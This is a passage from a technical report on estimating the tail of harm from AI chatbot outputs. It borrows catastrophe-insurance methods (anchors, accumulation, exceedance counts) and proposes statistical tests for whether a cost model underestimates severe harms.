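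That result is less reassuring for tails. Performance weights had the advantage because they produced narrower ranges, while their average calibration was slightly worse (0.43) than that of equal weights (0.54). *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which covers a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, describes the measure of narrowness as "tail insensitive". With 20 seed questions, only one answer should fall above a calibrated expert's 95% value, so there are too few questions to test the same expert's 99.9% value.

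Related questions weaken the test further. If a single surprise affects many of the answers, a well-calibrated expert can miss them all. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. A developer who based all the seed questions on one chatbot's failures would have the same problem.

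### From wind speed to score

The parts of a catastrophe model have rough counterparts for AI.

| Part | Hurricanes | AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Storms per year of each strength | Outputs per year at each score |
| Intensity | Wind speed | Cost-model score |
| Exposure | Buildings and their values | People and organisations that the output could affect |
| Vulnerability | Average damage at each wind speed | Average loss at each score |

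The rates come from the sampling and forecasting methods described earlier, and the vulnerability function comes from anchors with known losses. Suppose a developer has three anchors with scores of 2, 5 and 7 and average losses of $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, and wants to estimate the average loss at a score of 10.

The two-anchor formula gives k = 0.77 between the lower pair and 1.15 between the upper pair, so the answer depends on which value the developer uses.

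| Anchors used | k | Estimated loss at a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower two | 0.77 | $4.6 million |
| All three, with one fitted line | 0.91 | $12.7 million |
| Upper two | 1.15 | $32 million |

Removing the top anchor reduces the highest estimate by a factor of almost seven. It can also change the type of tail. If scores above the threshold have an exponential tail with a mean of 1, then ξ = k, so the lower two anchors imply a finite average harm and the upper two imply an infinite one.

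The fitted line is very uncertain because it rests on only three points, even though it looks like a sensible compromise between them. Under the usual assumptions for fitting a line to the logarithm of loss, the 95% confidence interval at a score of 10 runs from about $6,000 to $26 billion. More anchors, especially ones with high scores, would narrow it quickly. The developer can also look for a ceiling on losses, like the value of a house. A fraud can't take more than the victims have, for example, but the ceiling for a pathogen may be too high to help.

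Each anchor has to be the average loss over all outputs with the same score, including those that did no damage. Florida's commission asks modellers to divide hurricane losses by the value of all insured property in the affected area, including policies without a claim. Suppose one chatbot answer led to a $1 million loss and 9,999 others with the same score led to no loss. The average is $100, and a developer who used only the recorded incident would overstate it by a factor of 10,000.

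This also affects k. Suppose the $10,000 and $100,000 figures were losses from single incidents, and that one in 100 outputs at the lower score led to a loss but only one in 1,000 at the higher score. The average loss per output would then be $100 at both scores, and k would be zero.

### Where known losses could come from

The obvious sources of anchors are public databases of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which collect cases that have come to public attention. They rarely record how many similar outputs did no harm, which the developer needs to calculate an average. Companies also have good reasons to keep losses and settlements private.

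If larger losses are more likely to become public, the recorded tail will be too heavy. Suppose true losses follow a power law with ξ = 0.5, and a loss ten times as large is about three times as likely to enter the database. The recorded losses will then have a ξ of about 0.67, up to the size at which every loss becomes public, so even a model that fits the database perfectly would give the wrong tail.

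Severity ratings are not much more reliable. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings. It therefore uses only the order of severity levels. Its index, AIH, measures how a category's incidents are distributed across those levels, and political and physical harms had the highest concentration. This may help a regulator decide what to deal with first, but an index based only on order can't anchor severity to losses.

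The evidence for the index is also weaker than it seems. Vei and colleagues compare it with an older measure, the Criticality Index, and treat the strong correlation between the two as confirmation. They also say that each index is a linear transformation of the other when the data are ordinal. If so, the correlation follows from the algebra and provides no independent evidence for the index.

Lawsuits include monetary figures, such as the losses that Wolf River Electric claims in its case against Google. But the party seeking damages supplies those figures, and a court may arrive at very different ones.

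Cyber losses are another source of anchors, particularly for answers that help someone write malware. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage. That figure shows how bad malware can be, but the average loss from a chatbot's answer about malware would also depend on how often people use such answers and whether they could have managed without them.

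Insurance claims would be better data, as they were for hurricanes, but insurers may not collect many. Verisk, which builds catastrophe models and writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in US general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that excludes these losses avoids a tail risk it can't price, but it also gives up claims data that would help to price it. Specialist AI policies could supply the missing data, although their customers may be more careful than most.

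Insurers can also write scenarios, such as a faulty model update that disables thousands of businesses. Churney and Ma describe how some insurers did this for hurricanes in the 1980s. The scenarios were easy to run and explain, but they didn't show insurers other events that could cost as much or more. A scenario without an annual rate also can't be used to calculate an average annual loss or an exceedance curve.

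### A short record and changing threats

Hurricane modellers have records of more than a century of landfalls and a good understanding of wind, whereas chatbots came into wide use only at the end of 2022. If four years of use had produced no loss above some catastrophic level, the 3/n formula would give an upper bound of about 0.75 such losses a year. A longer record would help only if the early years resembled the later ones.

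The harm that a given score represents can change, whereas wind of a given speed exerts the same force every year. Retraining a cost model can change what a score of 7 means, and new tools can make the same answer more dangerous by helping people act on it. Attackers also look for gaps in the defences, while a storm's path doesn't depend on which houses are weakest. The developer would have to rescore the anchors after every retraining and update their losses as exposure changes.

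Annotators can't easily judge exposure from a response. They would give the same faulty accounting advice the same score whether it reached one shop or 100,000. Similarly, nobody could have used Hurricane Andrew's wind speed to predict how many houses Florida would build later.

### When many losses share one cause

Suppose 10,000 businesses use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The expected total is $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, the 1-in-1,000-year total is only about $130 million, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out.

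Now suppose all the businesses rely on the same model, and a tenth of each one's risk comes from a defect that would affect them all at once. Each business still has about a 1% chance of a loss, and the expected total is still about $100 million. But once in 1,000 years, on average, all 10,000 businesses each lose $1 million at the same time, for a total of $10 billion.

Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish these two situations. Annotators see one response at a time. Even if they judged its severity perfectly and the cost model reproduced their judgements perfectly, neither the judgements nor the model would contain any information about how many other customers would get the same response on the same day. Estimating the average rate of harmful outputs more accurately wouldn't help either, since the rate is the same in both situations.

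Insurers call this accumulation. Churney and Ma describe how insurers once marked insured buildings on maps with pins to avoid covering too many that a single fire could destroy. The practice had largely lapsed by the 1970s because it took so long and there had been no major catastrophes. Insurance Journal still lists accumulation among the lessons of Hurricane Andrew, warning that small, reasonable-looking accounts can add up to a peak that nobody has modelled.

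An AI version of the pin map would record the provider, model version and shared tools that each customer depends on. It needs no harm scale and no value of k. Since most deployments depend on a handful of providers, the map would probably show a few very large clusters.

### Models of terrorism and cyber attack

A defender of the analogy can reply that the structure of catastrophe models can still be useful without stable physics, because insurers already model threats with short records and intelligent adversaries. Understanding Uncertainty's *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes* notes that catastrophe modelling extends to terrorism.

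Terrorism models have been tested against too few extreme losses to show that their tails are right. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion, at a time when most US commercial policies covered terrorism without a separate charge. Modelling firms released terrorism models the following year. Congress also created a federal programme to share the largest losses, and no attack triggered a payment in the programme's first two decades.

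Cyber modellers have had more events to learn from, and those events show how much accumulation matters. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine, its initial target. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved. Besides modelling such losses, insurers have excluded some of them. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks, which removes part of the tail from those policies.

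These models are therefore a better precedent for finding concentrations of risk than for estimating the probability of catastrophes. An insurer can use one to see that too many customers depend on the same cloud service, and cap its total exposure, even if the estimated outage rate is wrong by a factor of ten. A developer could similarly limit the loss from a shared defect, even without an accurate estimate of its severity, by releasing updates to a small share of customers first.

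## Tests that expose an underestimated tail

Developers usually judge a cost model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that it orders the same way the annotators did. Suppose one test pair in 1,000 involves a severe harm, and a model orders all of those pairs correctly. If it ordered them at random instead, it would get half of them wrong, and its overall accuracy would fall by 0.05 percentage points. With 10,000 test pairs and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error is 0.43 points, so the drop would be too small to detect.

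Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Afsharrad and colleagues point out that it treats all correct predictions alike, however poorly calibrated they are. A model that scores the reservoir plan 0.1 above an insult gets the same credit as one that scores it 10 above. If k is 1, the first gap means the plan is 1.1 times as harmful as the insult, and the second means it is 22,000 times as harmful.

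### Average penalties and the tail index

A developer could instead test the whole predicted distribution of harm. Forecasters do this with scoring functions, which compare a forecast with what happened and return a penalty. These penalties are unrelated to a cost model's scores. Squared error, for example, is lowest on average when the forecast is the true mean, so a forecaster who wants a low penalty should report the mean honestly. Other functions do the same for the median or the 1-in-100 quantile.

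*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no scoring function can assess the tail index ξ. The proof uses mixtures. If some harms come from a light-tailed distribution with ξ = 0 and the rest from a heavy-tailed one with ξ = 0.5, the mixture has ξ = 0.5 however small the heavy-tailed share is, because nearly all sufficiently large harms come from the heavy-tailed distribution.

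Suppose a suitable scoring function did exist. It would have to give "0" a lower average penalty than "0.5" if all the harms came from the light-tailed distribution, and a higher one if they all came from the heavy-tailed distribution. The difference between the two average penalties changes linearly as the heavy-tailed share rises from 0 to 1, so the two answers must tie at some share in between. But "0.5" is the right answer for that mixture and should have the lower average penalty, which is a contradiction.

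Asking for the whole distribution instead of a single number doesn't help. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that a forecast with the wrong tail can get an average penalty arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Suppose harm follows the exponential distribution from the first table in this report, and a forecaster predicts a mixture of 9,999 parts exponential to one part power law. On the logarithmic score, a standard choice, the forecaster's average penalty is at most 0.0001 higher than a perfect forecast's. Yet the forecast gives a harm above 50 about 50 trillion times its true probability.

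Giving large harms more weight in the penalty doesn't help either. Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, had already proved this for weighted versions of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which weather forecasters often use. In their example, which uses a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.1, one bad forecast has both parameters doubled and another has both halved. They describe the two forecasts as impossible to tell apart because both have a penalty of about 0.7.

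That overstates the problem, since their own formula gives 0.79 for the doubled forecast and 0.68 for the halved one, compared with 0.58 for the truth. For someone who estimates harm, it is more worrying that the halved forecast, which understates the tail, gets a lower penalty than the doubled one. By the same formula, halving the parameters adds about the same penalty as multiplying them by 1.6. A developer who uses the CRPS to choose between imperfect models may therefore come to favour those that underestimate the tail.

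### What is still testable

Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, reply that the same argument would rule out scoring functions for ordinary quantities. For example, mixing in a tiny share of a strange distribution can change the variance by any amount while barely changing the average penalty. They attribute the problem to a lack of data. If the heavy-tailed part supplies one harm in 10,000 and a developer has 1,000 records, the records contain 0.1 such harms on average, and no method could detect them. They conclude that it is still reasonable to score forecasts of how often harm exceeds a fixed high level, and by how much.

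This seems right for a developer's purposes. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people mostly use ξ to estimate something else, such as a high quantile or CVaR, and that those quantities are easier to test.

Testing ξ itself requires the extra assumption that the tail is a power law. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, divide the largest observations by a high threshold and score only those ratios, raising the threshold as the sample grows. Under the power-law assumption, this ranks forecasts by how close their ξ is to the true value. With the logarithmic score, the best ξ is the Hill estimate, so a developer has to apply the method to harms, not raw scores. The threshold also has to be high enough that the tail beyond it is close to a power law. If harm followed the mixture above, the threshold would have to be at least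 about 16, and harms that large occur only about once in five million.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more practical check with two parts. The first is the occurrence ratio, the number of outcomes above a threshold divided by the number the forecasts predicted. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts predicted too few. The second checks severity. For each outcome above the threshold, the developer takes the exceedance, which is the amount above the threshold, and calculates the probability that the forecast gave to a smaller one. If the forecast is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, if the predicted exceedances are exponential with a mean of 1, an exceedance of 3 gets a value of 0.95. About one exceedance in 20 should have a value that high, and if one in five does, the predicted tail is too light.

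Both parts are necessary. A forecast that halves the true probability of every harm above the threshold has the right severities but an occurrence ratio of 2. Another forecast could predict the right number of exceedances overall but assign the largest ones to the wrong cases.

Allen and colleagues tested the method on 81,548 rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They corrected the raw forecasts in two ways, using either a logistic distribution, which has an exponential tail, or a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier one. The logistic version had an average CRPS about 1% better. At thresholds of 10 and 15 millimetres, though, it failed both parts of the tail check with p-values of practically zero. The other version did much better without being perfect, with a p-value of 0.01 for severity at 10 millimetres and 0.04 for occurrence at 15. (The tests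 treat the forecasts as independent, although one storm can soak several stations, so all of these p-values are probably too small.)

A forecast can also get steadily worse further into the tail. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) calculated occurrence ratios for forecasts of extreme heat in 2022. For a leading physics-based system, the ratio was 1.14 for temperatures above the 90th percentile and 1.48 for record-breaking ones. Two AI systems stayed between 0.94 and about 1 at every level. A developer who checked the physics-based system only at the 90th percentile would have thought it nearly right.

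A cost model with a fitted tail involves more steps than a weather forecast, and any step can fail. The six tests below start by checking the cost model alone and end by checking against actual harm.

### Accuracy by severity level

The easiest test is to report accuracy separately for minor, moderate and severe harms. Four hundred severe pairs are enough to measure an accuracy of 75% with a standard error of about two percentage points. Many of these pairs should contain two severe responses, because a model could correctly rank a poisoning plan as worse than an insult but do no better than chance when comparing two poisoning plans.

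Some benchmarks combine all their results into one weighted score instead. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tests medical advice, counts a moderate error as eight mild ones and a severe error as 24. Its designers chose those weights because they gave stable rankings of models, and did not base them on measured harm. Even with a weight of 24, guessing on the most severe 0.1% of pairs would lower the overall score by only 1.2 points, so it is better to report separate scores.

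The severity labels need checking too. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, had a language model write stricter and more lenient versions of the same safety rule and trained a reward model on the resulting pairs. Even after statistical filtering, only 85 of the 100 pairs they inspected by hand were in the intended order. If 15% of the pairs in a severity test were labelled in the wrong order, a perfect cost model would score 85%.

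Low accuracy on pairs of severe harms shows that the model ranks those harms poorly. High accuracy shows only that it ranks them in the right order, so a model that scores them all too close together can still pass. A model that reproduces its annotators' blind spots will also pass if the same kind of annotator labelled the test.

### Withholding the severest level

Most developers test a cost model on a random sample of their data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) points out that, for storms, the training and test sets can then contain equally extreme cases, so the test doesn't show whether a model can predict more extreme cases than it was trained on. A stricter test is to train the model without the most severe level and then test it on that level.

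In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all samples with tropical cyclones of about Category 3 or above from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They then tested the model on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the strongest class. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centre. The training data contained no pressures below 988 hectopascals in the tropics, and the model's forecasts barely went below 980, while the real storms fell below 970. When a forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that it would weaken.

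The model trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate on ordinary weather as a model trained on everything, so an average would have hidden its failure on those storms. A third model, which had lost the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones, did fine, so the failure came from the missing storms and not from the smaller dataset.

Later results for AI weather models are better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 cyclones and found that two operational AI systems improved on a physics-based ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than over the whole globe. But operational systems are trained on records that include strong cyclones, so this doesn't show that they could forecast strong cyclones without such examples in their training data.

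To test a cost model, the developer would remove every comparison and label that involves a severe response, retrain the model, and score the withheld responses. The developer would also need the same control, a model retrained after removing an equal number of milder comparisons at random. The test checks whether the model ranks the withheld responses above the moderate ones and whether it puts them far enough above. Suppose a ladder of human comparisons puts a withheld plan 6 above a moderate harm, while the model puts it 2 above. The ranking is right, but if k is 1, the model understates the plan's harm by a factor of about 55.

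Another useful test is to withhold severe responses from training, one category at a time. FourCastNet had some success forecasting Category 5 storms in one ocean if it had been trained on strong storms in another. A cost model trained on severe cyberattacks might similarly cope with severe poisonings. It might do better than FourCastNet, which started from random weights, because it is built on a language model already trained on a lot of text about poisons.

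This test measures how well a model extrapolates from moderate harms to severe ones. The finished model must also extrapolate from the most severe examples anyone has collected to catastrophes with no collected examples, and that gap may be larger.

### Simulated annotators

In a simulation, unlike in real life, the developer knows the true tail. The developer assigns each response a harm from a heavy-tailed distribution, simulates annotators who compare the responses with realistic noise and mistakes, and runs the whole pipeline on their answers, from training to the fitted tail. The fitted tail should match the tail of the distribution the developer started with.

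Taillardat and colleagues describe a convenient way to build a heavy tail for such tests. Each case has an exponential distribution whose mean is drawn at random from a specified distribution. Each case is therefore light-tailed, but the combined distribution has a ξ of exactly 0.25. Chatbot harms could well have this structure, with many kinds of response that differ widely in typical severity.

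Suppose a simulation sets ξ and k to 1, has large panels compare every output with an item at the threshold, and reverses 1% of the annotators' answers. The developer fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which makes no allowance for reversals. The 1-in-100 output has a true harm of 100 times the threshold harm, but the pipeline estimates 50 times. The 1-in-10,000 output has a true harm of 10,000 times the threshold harm, but the pipeline estimates 98 times. The developer can then rerun the simulation without reversals. If the pipeline now recovers the tail, the reversals caused the underestimate.

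One run isn't enough, because the fit varies by chance. With 200 runs, a developer can also estimate how often the pipeline's 95% intervals contain the true value, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

Invented harms are unrelated to the text of the responses, so a network can't learn to predict them from it. A developer can solve this by treating a second reward model's scores as the true values, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) did in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* when they compared 13 reward models. Converting the second model's scores with exp(k × score) would then give each response a known harm that depends on its text.

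Simulated annotators reflect only the developer's assumptions. If the simulation and the fit both assume logistic noise, the pipeline will pass even if real annotators' noise is far from logistic. Some runs should use a different link from the one the fit assumes, and some should let k rise with severity.

### Other links and anchors

The next test is to repeat the fit with each link function that passed the additivity check, and with different sets of anchors. If the estimated 1-in-10,000 harm changes by a factor of ten, the comparisons haven't determined it, even if the interval around each estimate is narrow.

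A developer with anchors can run a sharper version of this test by leaving out the highest anchor and predicting its harm from the others. In the earlier example with anchors at scores of 2, 5 and 7, extrapolating from the lower two gives a loss of $464,000 for the highest, less than half the actual $1 million. One low prediction could be due to chance or a bad anchor. But if the prediction is too low for most of the high anchors the developer can find, k is probably rising with severity, and the extrapolated tail is too light.

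Refitting with a different link function can't reveal an error that all the fits share. If annotators overlooked the danger in every pathogen protocol, the protocols would get low scores whichever link function was used.

### Counting exceedances

A developer can test the fitted tail against new outputs. Suppose they collect 100,000 and count those above the level that the fit predicts 1 in 10,000 outputs will exceed. If they find 19 when the fit predicts 10, the occurrence ratio is 1.9. When rare events are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of 19 or more when 10 are expected is about 0.007. The developer should conclude that the fit underestimates how often outputs exceed that level.

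A developer needs about 10 expected events to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate twice the predicted one. With 10 expected, a rule that raises the alarm at 16 or more events detects this underestimate 84% of the time and has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm. With nine expected, the best rule detects it 79% of the time. Raising the threshold to 19 with 10 expected would cut the chance of a false alarm to 0.7%, but would detect the underestimate only 62% of the time.

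The table gives approximate requirements for other errors, with 80% power and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| True rate as a multiple of the predicted rate | Expected exceedances | Outputs at the 1-in-10,000 level | Outputs at the 1-in-1,000,000 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 30 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 2 | 10 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3,000 | 300,000 |

Detecting a moderate underestimate takes more outputs than detecting a gross one. A test of 30,000 outputs can detect a 1.5-fold underestimate at the 1-in-1,000 level but only a threefold one at the 1-in-10,000 level.

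A passed test is weak evidence when the fit predicts few exceedances. If it predicts one and the true rate is twice as high, the developer will still see three or fewer 86% of the time, too few to reject the fit.

The severity part of the check needs even more data. Allen and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest difference between the observed and predicted shares of exceedances below any given value. With 20 exceedances, that difference must reach about 29 percentage points for the test to reject the forecast at the 5% level.

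The developer should count each cluster of near-copies once, as when fitting the tail, and should use outputs that were left out of the fit. Even then, the predicted and observed numbers may agree perfectly while the cost model misses a whole class of dangers, because both numbers are based only on scores.

### Experts and losses

Only evidence from outside the pipeline can expose that kind of mistake. The developer can ask experts to estimate how many people each of 50 outputs would probably hurt, without showing them the scores, and compare their estimates with the pipeline's. The sample has to include low-scoring outputs on dangerous subjects, because that is where the pipeline would have overlooked a danger.

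The pattern of disagreement helps identify the error. If the experts' figures are higher by the same factor at every score, the anchors have probably set the wrong unit. If the factor grows with the score, k is too low. If the experts identify a few low-scoring outputs as catastrophic, the cost model has failed to detect them, and changing the scale won't fix that. When individual estimates are typically off by a factor of ten but their errors are independent, the average over 50 outputs is still accurate to within a factor of about 1.4. Errors that all the experts share don't average out, so a panel with a track record on similar questions is much more useful than a large one.

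Where recorded losses exist, they can replace expert estimates, though loss records have gaps and biases. Checking only whether the cost model gave high scores to the outputs that led to disasters is a misleading test, because a forecaster who always predicts disaster will do very well on it. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

A test that uses only observed records can't reveal whether a forecast predicts records too often. Wessel and colleagues statistically corrected a physics-based forecast and counted how many record temperatures lay above its entire range of predictions. The forecast missed 9% to 16% of them, about as few as the better AI system, but it also predicted records about 1.4 times as often as they occurred. A developer should likewise check how many high-scoring outputs caused no harm.

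### Harm-aware accuracy

In "harm-aware ranking accuracy", which Shang and colleagues proposed in 2026, "harm" means damage to a chatbot's training, so the measure doesn't test how severe an AI's harms are. An error in a reward model is harmful if it slows the chatbot's improvement, and benign if it makes little difference.

Their measure, harm-aware accuracy, is the same as ordinary accuracy except that a reward model isn't penalized for preferring the worse of two responses if it scores that response below the chatbot's current average. The reason is that training won't make such a response more common. Suppose a reward model scores the reservoir plan slightly above a clumsy refusal, with both far below that average. This counts as a mistake under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy.

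Harm-aware accuracy is modestly better than ordinary accuracy at its intended purpose, predicting which reward model will produce the best chatbot. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and found that harm-aware accuracy was usually the better predictor. The correlations were still below 0.4, and some were negative.

The measure is poorly suited to the tail of harm to people, which depends mostly on improbable responses. A chatbot with a billion queries a day will produce some of these. Yet Shang and colleagues prove that errors on improbable responses have a negligible effect on training, and one version of their measure gives such responses less weight, though this weighting didn't consistently help. The theory also assumes that every reward lies between −1 and 1, so it doesn't allow one response to be a million times as bad as another.

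### From a failed test to its cause

The tests are most useful together because a single failure usually has several possible explanations. A simulation that recovers the tail suggests that the software and fitting method work, so a later failure on real data more likely comes from the annotators, the link or the anchors. A test can also stop being informative once a developer has used it to fix a fault. For example, *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) describes how to add a measure of tail miscalibration to the training objective. A developer who did this would need new data to check whether it worked.

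| What failed | Most likely fault | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is low only on severe pairs | Data: annotators can't judge these harms, or there are too few pairs | Have experts judge the same pairs; if they agree with each other, train on their answers |
| The model ranks withheld severe responses too low | Data: the model doesn't recognise the danger | Add severe examples from that category |
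| The model ranks withheld responses correctly but too close to milder ones | Data: scores level off beyond the training examples | Measure the gaps with a ladder and refit |
| The simulated tail doesn't come back, even with error-free annotators and the right link | Tail fit | Try other thresholds and check their stability |
| The simulated tail comes back only without reversed answers | Link: it has no error rate | Add one and estimate it from known-answer questions |
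| Estimates differ widely between links | Link | Collect comparisons a short step apart |
| Lower anchors predict too little harm for higher ones | Anchors, or a k that rises with severity | Recheck the top anchor and find more like it |
| Exceedances are too common at every level, by a similar factor | Data: the test prompts differ from real use | Sample prompts again and re-estimate the rate |
| Exceedances match at the threshold but are too common further out | Tail fit | Raise the threshold, or fit different kinds of harm separately |
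| Exceedances match, but experts or losses indicate more harm at high scores | Anchors | Recalculate k, with separate values for high and low scores |
| Experts find catastrophic outputs with low scores | Data | Retrain with expert labels before fitting any tail |
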